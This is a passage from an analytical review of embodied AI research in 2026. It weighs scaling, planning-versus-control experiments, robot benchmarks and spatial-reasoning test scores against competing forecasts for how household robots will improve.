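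The curve's correct prediction is more impressive than its smoothness. A curve with three adjustable numbers, such as a power law with a floor, can pass exactly through three points of this kind, so only the fourth point really tested it, and it passed. But that point was one doubling ahead, and Figure is betting that the trend will hold much further out. 极客公园 puts the company's initial commitment to computing power at $3.5 billion.

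The curve also measures prediction error rather than success. Figure has published household success rates only for no Index pretraining and for the full amount, not for the portions in between. Success might have risen steadily, or most of the 48-point gain might have come from the first portion. In the second case, another doubling would add very little. Running the three smaller models, which Figure already has, in the same homes would show which happened.

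### How far the 56% can be trusted

If the 420 trials were independent, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. They were probably not independent. A cramped bedroom or a slippery table affects every attempt in the same home, so the fourteenth trial there adds less information than the first. Statisticians allow for this with a correction for clustering:

$$\text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl(1+(m-1)\rho\bigr)}$$

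Here $p$ is the success rate, $n$ the number of trials, $m$ the number per home and $\rho$ the correlation between trials in the same home. With $p = 0.564$, $n = 420$ and $m = 14$, setting $\rho = 0$ gives a margin of ±5 points. With $\rho = 0.2$, the term in the outer brackets is 3.6, so the 420 trials are equivalent to about 117 independent ones and the margin grows to ±9 points. The success rate in similar homes could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 65%, so the trials are not strong enough evidence that Helix 2.5 completes most chores in a new home.

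The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, but one of Figure's results limits how high it could be. 极客公园 reports that the robot succeeded at least once in each of the 30 homes. If $\rho$ were 0.5, the robot would fail almost every time in some homes. Under the beta-binomial, a standard model of such variation, the chance of at least one success in 14 attempts in every home would be only about 3%. With $\rho = 0.2$, it would be about 70%. Publishing the results for each home would allow the correlation to be measured.

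The effect of Index is larger than the margin of error under any of these assumptions. The difference is 48 points, with a margin of about 10 if $\rho = 0.2$ in both versions. Even if every trial in a home had the same outcome, so that 30 homes amounted to 30 trials, the margin would be about 20.

Repeating the chores in the same homes would do little to narrow the range. With $\rho = 0.2$, unlimited trials in 30 homes would still leave a margin of almost eight points, whereas one trial in each of 420 homes would reduce it to five. No formula corrects for how the homes were chosen, either. Figure rented all 30 in one prosperous region, and the reporter for 极客公园 thought they still looked like well-lit show flats. A buyer would learn more from trials in 30 more homes drawn at random from a city's addresses, with the owners' clutter left on the floor, than from another thousand trials in the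 rented ones.

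## Whether better general AI models make better robot controllers

Figure kept its network fixed and changed the recordings the network learned from. To test the multimodal-scaling forecast, researchers would instead keep the robot and its skills fixed and swap in successively stronger general models. If the forecast is right, success should rise with each new model, in grasping and fitting parts together as well as in planning.

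The other forecasts, again by inference, also allow some of that rise. If the robot-data forecast is right, a better general model will make fewer planning errors, but grasps will fail as often as before because that depends on the robot's training. The simulation forecast implies much the same, except that the missing skills could come from practice in simulation. The new-architecture forecast implies that general models will stop improving on steps where the robot has to foresee the effect of its own movement, and that planners that search with a world model will do better there. A higher overall success rate fits all four forecasts, so it is more useful to measure which kind of failure became rarer.

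### HomeBody's kitchen

Many humanoid robots use a vision-language model to interpret the instruction, a vision-language-action model (VLA) to turn it into movement commands, and a low-level controller to carry them out. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu et al., 2026), a project from Stanford and Caltech, removed the VLA and had GPT-6 Astra direct a Unitree G1 humanoid by choosing from a library of ready-made motor skills.

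The researchers put the robot in a kitchen it had never seen and told it to explore. Astra chose where to walk, while the robot recorded video, depth images, laser scans and its own joint positions. Astra used these recordings to build a three-dimensional copy of the kitchen in a simulator, so that it could reason about things out of view. When a person gave an instruction, Astra chose a skill and a target, received a report of what had happened, and chose again. The skills were walking to a place on the map, picking up an object, putting it down, opening a drawer and taking something out of it.

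In one task, the robot had to gather the coffee bags in the middle of the kitchen and throw away the cartons of spoiled milk and juice. In the other, a person asked for medicine that was out of sight. HomeBody found the right drawer using its stored images, opened it by hooking the handle and walking backwards, and handed the medicine over.

Astra supplied the map, interpreted the request and chose the order of the steps, while the library supplied the walking, the grasping and the trick with the drawer. The library's skills also retried some failed movements on their own. Nobody trained the robot on data from this kitchen, which is a real achievement for the multimodal-scaling side. But videos of two tasks in one kitchen are not enough to establish a success rate or show how much depended on Astra. Huh and colleagues describe the VLM as plug-and-play, so they could measure both by running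 each errand fifty times with Astra and fifty times with an older model.

### Separating planning from control

Google has run an experiment of this kind. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports tests of two kinds of two-armed robot on eight long tasks, such as packing a suitcase and sorting rubbish by local rules. The same VLA moved the arms throughout, but the planner was either Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model, or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a version of Gemini specialised for reasoning about the physical world. The team sorted the failures by cause.

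| Outcome of a subtask | Gemini 2.5 Flash plans | Robotics-ER 1.5 plans |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Movement failed | 13% | 9% |
| Planner ended the step too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Success | 55.5% | 78% |

At first glance, planning accounts for 16.5 of the 22.5 points gained, or nearly three-quarters. But the arms can only show a failure of their own when the plan is right, so a fairer split multiplies conditional probabilities:

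$$S = P \times A \times D$$

$P$ is the chance that the plan is correct, $A$ is the chance that the movement then works, and $D$ is the chance that the planner then ends the step at the right time. This assumes that each failed subtask had one cause and that the causes arise in that order.

With Flash, $P$ was 74.5%, and the movement failed in 13% of all subtasks, or 17% of that 74.5%. If the VLA had kept failing at that rate, failed movements would have risen to about 16% of all subtasks, because the better planner gave it more chances to fail. They fell to 9% instead. $A$ therefore rose from 83% to 90% although the VLA was unchanged, while $P$ rose to 91% and $D$ from 90% to 95%. On a logarithmic scale, where the contributions add up, planning ($P$) accounted for 59% of the improvement, movement ($A$) for 26% and timing ($D$) for 15%.

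The rise in $A$ may be partly luck, but a planner can also make movement easier, for instance by wording instructions so that the VLA understands them. Better planning can therefore look like better control, and a drop in failed grasps does not prove that the VLA itself has become better at grasping.

The experiment's results support the multimodal-scaling forecast less than they appear to, because Robotics-ER 1.5 was not a stronger general model. Google describes its general abilities as comparable to those of other models in its class. It was stronger at physical reasoning, so the results show that a better planner helps, but not that general scaling will produce one.

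*LADDER* (2026) gives a rough upper limit on what better planning can add. In its 145 simulated tasks, a robot arm must put between one and ten objects in place, and the longer tasks mostly add objects to a scene from a shorter one. Learned policies succeeded 11% of the time when they received the whole instruction at once, and 25% of the time when a VLM split the instruction into steps and checked each result. With the correct steps and a perfect check from the simulator, they succeeded 29.6% of the time. A flawless planner would therefore have improved on the VLM by less than five percentage points, unless it responded to failure in a better way than retrying the same step.

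Planning had little room to improve in any case. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, split 91.0% of the instructions correctly, and Astra split 91.7%.

The best result in *LADDER* was a 62% success rate, which Astra achieved by calling simple motion commands instead of learned policies and looking at the scene after each command. This counts against the robot-data forecast, since the policies that Astra beat had learned from robot demonstrations. However, the motion commands used exact depth measurements from the simulator, and every task involved only picking things up and putting them down.

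### Swapping the model on one robot

Leet and colleagues ran the broadest test of swapping models on a physical robot. They connected nine general models to the same pair of robot arms, without a skill library, and gave each model six tasks, with 20 trials per task and at most 40 actions per trial. The best average score among the models released so far doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026 (95% confidence interval 36 to 60 days). The top score was 48%, with credit for partial progress, so it can double only once more.

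The rate of failed grasps fell. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, closed its gripper on nothing in 64% of attempts. Its successors GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 59% and 46%, and Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 32% to 39%. The robot had not changed, so general models had become better at part of control as well as at planning, which the robot-data forecast does not predict.

The improvement may be slowing, though. Claude Opus 5, one of the weaker models overall, missed only 33% of its grasps. It scored badly because it took an average of 6.7 actions to position the gripper. Opus 5.5 was much more efficient but not clearly more accurate. If later models also miss about a third of their grasps, the remaining errors may come from the cameras, the arms or the lack of touch.

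The rise is even steeper in simulation, and it starts lower. On RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 succeeded 0.9% of the time and Astra 22.5%, compared with 19.3% for the best trained policy. But on the tasks that needed precision, Astra succeeded 4% of the time and the trained policy 17%.

Such comparisons depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes observations to the model and carries out its commands. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI coding agents on 456 hard simulated tasks and ran three models in each of two harnesses.

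| Model | Success in Codex | Success in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 34% | 22% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 29% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26% | 25% |

Astra leads in Codex, which its own developer makes, and comes narrowly last in Claude Code. Each figure has a margin of error of about four points, so the order in Claude Code means little, but Astra's 12-point drop from Codex to Claude Code is hard to dismiss. *ReWeave* (2026) reached 58% on RoboDojo after revising its harness over as many as ten rounds per task, but it still failed all ten attempts at folding clothes and all ten at hanging up mugs.

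Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each stacked bowls successfully in at least 70% of trials on Leet and colleagues' real robot. All four scored zero on a simulated version of the task in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, where they repeatedly failed to grip the rim and ran out of steps. Either result alone could easily mislead a reader about what general models can do.

Stronger general models also do not always make better controllers. In *HumanCLAW* (2026), which tests whether VLMs can steer a human-like body, the open model Gemma-4-31B beat GPT-5.5 and Claude-4.8 on all three measures of success. Gemma found its target 58% of the time but reached it only 29% of the time, and every other model also found targets more often than it reached them.

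### What the strongest models get wrong

Once a model plans well, most of its failures happen when the robot touches an object. In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, the four models scored 86% to 99% on following instructions but only 39% to 47% on general manipulation, where trained policies scored 63% to 66%.

*AgentRoboCritic* examines these failures in more detail by having Astra state its intention before every movement on 12 benchmarks and a second copy of Astra judge whether the movement achieved it. Only 0.2% of failed movements involved the wrong object, category or order. Failed grasps were the most common problem on nine of the ten benchmarks that were not designed around touch. Three in five of these grasps failed as the gripper closed, usually because it caught only an edge of the object or closed beside it.

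The 0.2% figure understates Astra's planning errors. The critic recorded a wrong choice only if the movement contradicted Astra's stated intention, so it did not count bad plans that Astra carried out as stated. The finding about grasps is more reliable because it does not depend on whether the plan was sensible.

Better vision might not be enough for a model to handle the hardest contacts. Wang and colleagues reran 91 attempts in which Astra had failed at a step that needed precision. A second attempt without help succeeded in 19% of them. Giving Astra the exact position of every object raised this only to 21%, while letting it reset the scene and try again raised it to 36%. The failures seem to have come more from a lack of practice with these movements than from a lack of information about the scene, which fits the robot-data and simulation forecasts better than the multimodal-scaling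 one.

Wu and colleagues reached a related conclusion by having Astra command the robot's joints directly. Astra succeeded only 20% of the time, and they infer that its strength does not come mainly from a learned sense of how robots move. In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, Astra completed eight of ten tasks through joint commands, but the tasks were easier, mostly picking up a named object, and the harness gave Astra the arm positions corresponding to the current joint angles.

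### Letting the model write the controller

When a general model writes a program to control a robot, the program can react many times a second while the model is still processing. This avoids one weakness of having the model control the robot directly. In older systems, the finished program determined each next step and could handle only the cases its author had foreseen. In *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026), coding agents write, test and revise a lasting collection of robot tools, and a frontier model picks each tool after seeing the result of the last one.

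Wang and colleagues let their agents choose how to control the robot. When the simulation paused while the agent thought, 61% of sampled attempts controlled the robot one small batch of movements at a time. When the simulation kept running, 97% used a program. Both models still solved fewer of the 54 tasks tested both ways when there were no pauses. Astra solved 23 with pauses and 17 without, and Opus 5.5 solved 10 with pauses and 4 without.

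A simulated football match tested whether agents could train a policy. Each agent had to control two humanoids joint by joint, so it had to work out how to make them walk. In one version, agents had a graphics processor, a reinforcement learning library and an example of how to train. In 10 of the 12 attempts with pauses, they trained a policy, and they won three of those 10. Without that equipment, agents wrote the walking movements by hand and lost or drew all 12 matches. The winners' motor skill came from simulated practice that a general model had organised, so both the multimodal-scaling and simulation camps can cite the result as support.

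### Whether a better VLM makes a better VLA

*VLM4VLA* (2026) built VLAs from a range of VLMs to test whether a VLM's scores on general questions about images predict how well the resulting VLA controls a robot. The scores were highly correlated with the VLAs' success on the simulated benchmark Calvin but showed no apparent correlation with it on Simpler or LIBERO. On both of those, the best policy came from KosMos-2, the smallest VLM in the comparison.

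The null result on LIBERO is weak evidence against the multimodal-scaling forecast, since a robot can pass that benchmark with memorised movements. Calvin gives the robot five instructions in a row, so understanding language may matter more there.

Robot training can also damage the VLM's existing knowledge. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *APT* that a demonstration pairs hundreds of images and movements with a single sentence. A new action component therefore learns to act on the images and ignore the words, and the corrections it sends back during training weaken the VLM's grasp of language. The researchers tested policies on a version of LIBERO with objects moved or the instruction changed to name a different object. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded. π0.5, whose training shields the VLM from those corrections, averaged an 11% success rate. The researchers' own method first trains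 the action component without language, and its best version averaged 27%.

This may explain why π0.5's extra web data helped it recognise unfamiliar objects but made no significant difference to its performance on chores. *RoboSemanticBench* (2026) allows a cleaner check because it keeps the movement the same and varies only the meaning of the instruction. If a stronger VLM raised success on such a test, the gain could not come from better motor skill.

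### Does a skill library hide the hard part?

A sceptic can object that HomeBody succeeded because someone had already solved the physical problem. The robot-data camp thinks grasping a carton and opening a drawer require years of recordings, but Astra was given these skills ready-made. The tasks also matched the skills in the library. Nobody asked the robot to wipe the counter or fold a tea towel, which would have required skills the library didn't have.

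The best reply is that such skills may soon be easy to acquire. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026), frontier models wrote programs for two simulated tasks, taking the lid off a gift box and moving a block from the box to a tray. The programs could read the exact state of the simulator, and they succeeded from 96.7% of 2,048 starting positions. The researchers then trained π0.5 on 1,000 of the successful runs. Using only camera images and joint readings, π0.5 raised its success rate from 0% to 53%, and it did equally well with unfamiliar positions and physics. Opus 5.5 had the same success rate when it controlled the robot step by step, but it took 29 minutes per task, compared with two for π0.5.

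*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that Google's smallest VLA can typically adapt to a new two-armed robot with fewer than 200 examples, another sign that adaptation now needs less data. Physical Intelligence, a leading collector of robot data, now writes that the bottleneck is increasingly how a robot uses its skills during a long task, including remembering where things are and what has already failed.

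The reply is only partly convincing so far. Both π0.5 and Google's VLA had already learned from a lot of robot data, which partly explains why adding the next skill took so little. A skill that works 53% of the time is also too unreliable to be a good addition to a library. If a chore takes ten such steps and the robot gets one try at each, it will finish about once in 570 attempts. At 99% per step, it would finish nine times in ten.

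HomeBody could test the reply directly. The researchers could ask Astra to add a missing skill, such as wiping a counter, without human demonstrations, and then record the hours, the cost and the failures in kitchens it had never seen.

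## Spatial reasoning test scores by training method

HomeBody could aim its skills only because Astra had worked out where the drawer and the cartons were. Researchers can test this ability without a robot by showing a model pictures of a room and asking about the layout. Such tests are cheap to run. In 2026, several teams gave the same questions to general models, specially tuned models and partly redesigned models. Almost every kind of model has improved, so sorting the scores by training method is more useful for judging the forecasts than sorting them by date.

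### What the four tests ask

VSI-Bench has over 5,000 questions about videos of indoor scenes, in eight categories that include counting objects, estimating sizes and distances, and planning routes. *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues) describes a training set with questions of the same type. In one, a robot stands at an ottoman facing a storage organiser and has to reach the radiator. The model must choose which way the robot should turn before going forward to the dresser, and the correct answer is to turn back.

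Researchers wrote each MMSI-Bench question by hand, and each requires information from several pictures. In one question, the camera faced the west side of the room for the first picture, and the model has to work out which way it faced for the second.

MindCube tests whether a model can combine two to four views of a scene into one layout. *Internalizing Multi-View Geometry for Spatial Intelligence* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the skill with two snapshots of a room, one towards the window and one towards the door. The model must infer that the window is to the left of someone who stands by the sofa and faces the shelf, though neither snapshot shows the room from there. Both teams used MindCube-Tiny, a version with 1,050 questions.

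ViewSpatial has 5,712 questions about where things are from the viewpoint of the camera or of a person in the scene. A similar question in the training set of Cai and colleagues is where the tap is for someone who stands at the stove and faces an electrical socket. (It is behind them, to the right.)

Cai and colleagues published all the figures in this table. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so its scores are only a starting point.

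| Test | Guessing | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 34.0% | 55.0% | 79.2% |
| MMSI-Bench | 25.0% | 41.8% | 97.2% |
| MindCube-Tiny | 33.0% | 56.3% | 94.5% |
| ViewSpatial | 26.3% | 45.6% | Not given |

### What the forecasts imply about the scores

No camp has published predictions about these tests, so these are inferences. If the multimodal-scaling forecast is right, new general models should overtake small models tuned for spatial questions. The simulation forecast implies that training on artificial scenes will raise scores on pictures of real rooms. If the new-architecture forecast is right, a standard model tuned on more questions should level off well below the human score, and a model that also learns to represent a scene in three dimensions should score clearly higher after training on the same questions.

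The robot-data forecast implies little about the scores themselves. Its supporters could accept that a model will soon answer every question about a living room and still drop a mug when controlling a robot there. They should expect only a weak link between test scores and robot performance.

### General models against tuned ones

Fu and colleagues tested the newest general models. The table compares them with SenseNova-SI, a family of models that Cai and colleagues trained on about eight million examples, most of them spatial. Both teams followed the EASI scoring protocol.

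| Training | Model | MindCube-Tiny | ViewSpatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | GPT-6 Astra | 84.2% | 57.0% |
| General | Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.9% | 56.0% |
| General | Hy4, from Tencent | 90.6% | 55.8% |
| General, small | InternVL3-8B | 41.5% | 38.7% |
| The same model, tuned on eight million examples | SenseNova-SI | 85.7% | 54.7% |
| General, small | Qwen3.5-9B | 49.9% | 45.9% |
| The same model, tuned on spatial questions | Qwen3.5-9B with reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 52.2% |
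| The same questions, with added geometry | S-Mind | 88.7% | 58.1% |

In just over a year, the score of OpenAI's leading general model on MindCube-Tiny rose from 56% to 84%, as the multimodal-scaling forecast implies it would. Astra may be capable of a higher score, because Fu and colleagues ran it and Opus 5.5 at low reasoning effort. But a model with only eight billion parameters scored just as high after tuning. On these two tests, the general models have caught up with the tuned ones but have not clearly surpassed them.

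The comparison may also make the general models look better than they are. MindCube has a public set of 10,000 training questions. A developer could easily have included them in general training, and readers can't tell from a score whether this happened.

ViewSpatial is harder to interpret. Every strong model in the table scores between 54% and 59%, whatever its training. The methods might all share a real limit, or many of the questions might be ambiguous or have incorrect answer keys. A human score would help show which. If people scored 95%, the narrow range would be good evidence that all of these models lack something, and if they scored 65%, the models would be close to the ceiling.

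None of these papers reports a score for Astra or Opus 5.5 on VSI-Bench or MMSI-Bench. *SpatialMind* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested three other general models from 2026 on VSI-Bench, and the best, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 56.5%. That is hardly better than GPT-5's score, but Flash is Google's cheaper line, so the result is weak evidence that progress has stalled. Small differences between papers also mean little, since two of the papers discussed here report different VSI-Bench scores for Gemini 3 Pro, 52.5% and 56.0%.

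Fu and colleagues tested the effect of scale more cleanly by running five sizes of Qwen3.5 without any tuning. Average accuracy on four spatial tests rose with each increase in size, from 38.9% at 0.8 billion parameters to 56.9% at 27 billion. But on the 274 MindCube-Tiny questions with exactly two pictures, accuracy stayed between 36% and 42%. In this family, larger models answered more questions correctly overall but were little better at relating one view to another. Frontier models are probably much larger, so this ability may still appear at greater scale.

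### How much geometry adds to the same questions

S-Mind and Astra differ in almost everything, so the useful comparison is between the small model and a copy trained on the same questions without the geometry. Two teams have published such controls.

S-Mind adds a few extra tokens after the pictures. Training forces the network's internal state at these tokens to encode the three-dimensional position of each patch of each picture, and where each camera stood. When the model's reasoning moves to a new viewpoint, the model writes the tokens again, and they now have to encode the same scene from there. If $p$ is a point's position relative to the first camera, and $T_v$ describes the position and direction of the new viewpoint $v$, training pushes the decoded position $\hat{p}_v$ towards

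$$\hat{p}_v = T_v^{-1}\,p$$

SpatialMind runs a separate network, VGGT, which reconstructs geometry from ordinary pictures, and feeds the results into the language model. A gate gives more weight to fine detail or to the overall layout, depending on the question.

In the table, the S-Mind figures are averages over MindCube-Tiny, ViewSpatial, and parts of SPAR-Bench and BLINK. The SpatialMind figures are for VSI-Bench.

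| Model | Untuned | Tuned on spatial questions | With added geometry | Share of gain from the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-Mind, 4 billion parameters | 50.6% | 65.1% | 72.8% | 65% |
| S-Mind, 9 billion | 54.2% | 67.3% | 74.0% | 66% |
| SpatialMind, 5 billion | 50.1% | 66.5% | 71.5% | 77% |

Most of the improvement comes from practising on spatial questions, and geometry adds five to eight points. This is respectable evidence that a model should learn an explicit representation of the scene, but weaker evidence for a new architecture, because the geometry also brought extra information. S-Mind learned from pictures with known camera positions, and VGGT had already been trained when Zhao, Tan and colleagues used it. When Fu and colleagues added the extra tokens without training them on positions, accuracy changed by at most 1.2 points, so the gain came from training a standard network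 to learn the positions.

They also examined what the models had learned from ordinary tuning. They froze each model and trained a small decoder to read three-dimensional positions from its internal states. The hard part was placing points from the later pictures relative to the first camera, which is possible only if the model has related the pictures to each other. The decoder placed 11% of these points correctly in the untuned 4-billion-parameter model, 16% after tuning, and 65% in S-Mind. A decoder with no geometry to read placed about 9% correctly. The gap was similar on the two-picture questions, which the tuned models answered correctly 53% to 57% of the time and S-Mind 96%.

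The tuned models' errors on the two-picture questions suggest that the decoder didn't miss much, although a weak decoder might miss knowledge that the model stores in another form. Every one of those errors put the second camera on the wrong side, as in a mirror. A supporter of LeCun could fairly cite this as a case of scores rising faster than understanding. S-Mind also works out how a scene would look from elsewhere without drawing a picture, which resembles the abstract prediction that LeCun recommends. However, it learned to do this from labelled positions in rooms where nothing moves, whereas LeCun wants machines to learn from raw video of a changing world.

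### Practice with virtual blocks

Results from a very small training set give the simulation forecast some support. In *SpatialBlock*, Ryu, Kim and Yang (2026) generated 15,000 puzzles about stacks of coloured blocks. The model has to work out how a stack looks from one side, how it looks after a rotation, or what shape two stacks make together. GPT-5 solved 44% of such puzzles. After training to give the answer directly, four small models solved about 95% or more.

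The models had not trained on MindCube, but their scores on it rose by 10 to 25 points, to between 49% and 51%. Since the training contained no pictures of real rooms, this looks like real transfer from an artificial world. The largest gain is misleading, though, because that model started at 26%, below the 33% expected from guessing. Some of its improvement may have come from learning to answer multiple-choice questions properly.

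On MMSI-Bench, gains ranged from 0.3 to 3.1 points, and no model reached 30%. Ryu and colleagues note that models trained to answer directly do best on tests with viewpoint changes of exactly 90 degrees. The block puzzles include many such turns, while the camera positions in MMSI-Bench vary more.

The choice of puzzle also mattered. The team built another set of the same size that used blocks to ask the usual questions about direction and distance. Training on it lowered one model's MindCube score from 39% to 33%, while training on the stacking puzzles raised it to 49%. An equal amount of training on questions about real scenes produced a score of 44.5%. If this holds for larger models, the design of simulated practice matters more than how closely it resembles a home.

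Training on other simulated data has transferred less well. In *ChainSpace*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 50,000 questions from virtual houses, and its scores on VSI-Bench, MMSI-Bench and MindCube rose by less than two points each.

### Spatial skill learned from text

All the models discussed so far had seen a great many images before tuning. In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how much those images contribute. They trained pairs of models from scratch at six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters. Both models in a pair received the same text in the same order, including the text that accompanied images, but one saw the images and the other received blank padding in their place. Both models then took 15 text-only tests of spatial skills such as following a route or planning how to rearrange blocks.

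Scores rose with model size from 15.4% to 44.3% for models trained with images, and from 15.1% to 39.9% for models trained without them. The gain without images was about 86% as large as the gain with them. The advantage from images did not grow steadily with size. It was 3.6 points for the second-smallest model, about 1.2 points for two of the middle ones and 4.4 points for the largest. Each size had only one pair of runs, so some of this variation may be chance.

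During the largest model's training, images helped most consistently with planning, navigation and keeping track of where things are. On average, they made almost no difference to geometry, physical common sense or simple relations such as "left of". One plausible explanation is that text conveys facts and relations quite well but gives less practice in keeping track of a whole arrangement as things move.

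Much spatial skill can evidently come from language and scale. This fits the multimodal-scaling forecast's claim that general training teaches more than its developers intended, but it is some evidence against the view that images are the main source. However, text-only tests favour what text can teach, and they can't show how well a model would find the mug in a photograph. The results also don't count against LeCun, because the models were trained only to predict text, and even the ones that saw images never had to predict what they would see next.

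### Familiar rooms and answers without looking

High scores on these tests can come from training on similar material. VSI-Bench uses scanned rooms from three collections, ScanNet, ScanNet++ and ARKitScenes. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained models on other rooms from the same collections. No room appeared in both the training data and the test, but the filming, types of home and style of question were similar.

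The two models gained 9.9 and 6.8 points on VSI-Bench. On five other spatial tests, including the other three described here, they gained an average of 1.5 and 1.3 points. If the models had become generally better at spatial reasoning, more of the improvement should have carried over. The training was still efficient, since training on 25,600 questions chosen to match the model's current ability worked better than training on 322,000 that followed fixed templates.

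MindCube is an even starker example. Zhao, Tan and colleagues compared two versions of SpatialStack, an earlier model with added geometry. The original version scored 41.5% on MindCube. The version trained on their own data mixture, which includes MindCube questions, scored 94.5%, equal to the human score on MindCube-Tiny. Both versions had the same design, so the data made the difference. SenseNova-SI and S-Mind were also trained on MindCube's training questions. SpatialBlock's scores of 49% to 51% may therefore be more informative than their much higher scores of 86% to 89%.

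A model can also score well without using the pictures. It can infer answers from typical room sizes and desk heights, or from the wording of a question. Cai and colleagues tested this by removing the pictures from MindCube-Tiny.

| Model | With pictures | Without pictures |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier model tuned on MindCube | 51.7% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.9% | 39.7% |
| SenseNova-SI | 85.6% | 52.5% |

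The earlier model had learned almost nothing from the pictures. SenseNova-SI clearly used them, but without them it still scored 19.5 points above guessing, which was more than a third of its lead with them. Gemini 3 Pro depended less on clues outside the pictures, probably because it had less training on questions of this kind.

VSI-Debiased is a version of VSI-Bench without the questions that a model can answer from the text alone. SenseNova-SI and the two models from Zhao, Wu and colleagues each score about six points lower on it than on VSI-Bench. A drop of that size is not alarming, because removing easy questions lowers the score even of a model that relies on the visual input.

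Tuning can also make a model worse at related tasks. When Cai and colleagues tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on their eight million examples, its MindCube-Tiny score rose by 44 points, but its scores fell by about five points on both BLINK and EmbSpatial, which tests spatial relations from the viewpoint of someone in the room. They found that the benefit of adding data gradually shrank, and they doubt that data alone will bring models to the human level. Their doubt fits the new-architecture forecast, but they didn't change the model's design or what it learned to predict, so their results don't show whether either change would help more.

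MMSI-Bench may be the hardest of the four to prepare for because its questions do not come from templates. SenseNova-SI scored 43.3%, up from 28.0% before tuning, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 45.2%. Both are less than half the human score. A high score from Astra or its successors would be more convincing here than on MindCube.

### One right answer and several in a row

A robot that tidies a room has to judge positions correctly again and again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested models on questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 86%. A model that is right 97% of the time would get five independent answers in a row right about 86% of the time.

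Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the best models now miss easy questions more often by misreading the picture than by reasoning badly. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also reports persistent weaknesses in multimodal models, on 2,876 visual questions chosen to be easy for people. Misreading pictures is a different failure from the one Fu and colleagues found in small models, which usually read each picture correctly but could not combine several. A larger model may have partly learned to combine pictures but still misread them, and a robot needs to do both correctly.

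Zhang, Gu and colleagues tested whether models answer related questions about the same home consistently. They wrote 1,304 chains of three questions about videos of house tours. For example, a model has to count the lamps in the whole home, then in each room, and then in one part of a room. GPT-5 got 48% of the individual questions right but scored 33% on a measure that gives extra credit for getting linked answers right together.

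They take such gaps as a sign that accuracy on single questions overstates spatial ability. But most of this gap comes from the scoring formula, which gives little credit for isolated correct answers. A model that got each question right 48% of the time, independently of the others, would score about 23%. GPT-5's correct answers therefore cluster within chains. It may have maintained a stable representation of the home, or some videos may have been easier than others.

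SenseNova-SI had a less encouraging result. It improved the share of fully correct chains by only 0.4 points over the model it started from, which could easily be chance. Training on eight million separate examples apparently did little to make its answers consistent with one another.

### Whether the scores predict robot success

People's own results are a reason to doubt that these scores reflect physical skill. On VSI-Bench's measurement questions, which cover distance, object size and room size, people average about 51%, and the 10-billion-parameter version of SpatialMind averages 74%. On the other five categories, people average 96% and SpatialMind 72%. *FlowBench* (2026) found a similar pattern, with people right on 87% of questions that compared objects but only 71% of those that required a distance. Yet people pick up mugs far more reliably than robots do, so they evidently don't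 rely on the ability to state a distance in metres to guide their hands.

The scoring of these questions is also too lenient for robot control. VSI-Bench compares a numerical answer with ten tolerances and gives a tenth of a point for each one it meets:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{\theta}\mathbf{1}\!\left(\frac{|\hat{y}-y|}{y} < 1-\theta\right), \qquad \theta = 0.50,\, 0.55,\, \dots,\, 0.95$$

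Here $y$ is the true value and $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer. An answer that is wrong by 12% gets 80% of the credit. For a mug 70 centimetres away, a 12% error is more than eight centimetres, which is enough for the gripper to miss it. The questions about direction are even coarser, since "behind and to the right" is an acceptable answer to most of them.

Route planning is closer to what a mobile robot does, and it is SpatialMind's weakest category, at 47% compared with 96% for people. Zhao, Wu and colleagues left route planning out of their training because they could not generate and check good examples automatically. An overall average is therefore least informative about one of the skills a household robot most obviously needs.

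Direct evidence about robots is limited and mixed. Cai and colleagues report that SenseNova-SI did better than its starting model at robot manipulation tasks in EmbodiedBench without any training on those tasks, which suggests that spatial tuning can help a model that plans a robot's actions. However, *VLM4VLA* found that scores on general image-question tests predicted a policy's success on only one of three simulated robot benchmarks.

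The results for Astra and Opus 5.5 also suggest a loose connection between spatial test scores and robot performance. The two models score within about a point of each other on both MindCube-Tiny and ViewSpatial, yet Astra clearly beat Opus 5.5 on the robot tasks in *Embodied First Exam* with only one of the two harnesses. Two models are far too few to measure a correlation. But giving Astra the exact position of every object also did little to help with failed precision steps, so better spatial perception would probably not have prevented most of those failures.

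Spatial skill probably matters more before contact, when the robot has to remember which room the mug is in or find a drawer that is out of sight. Even then, a robot can partly make up for a weak model by building a map, as HomeBody did, but this takes longer, at least with current tools. Fu and colleagues compared S-Mind with a system that used the same small model but called outside software to reconstruct each scene. That system took 112 seconds per MindCube-Tiny question and scored 57%, while S-Mind took 1.4 seconds and scored 88%.

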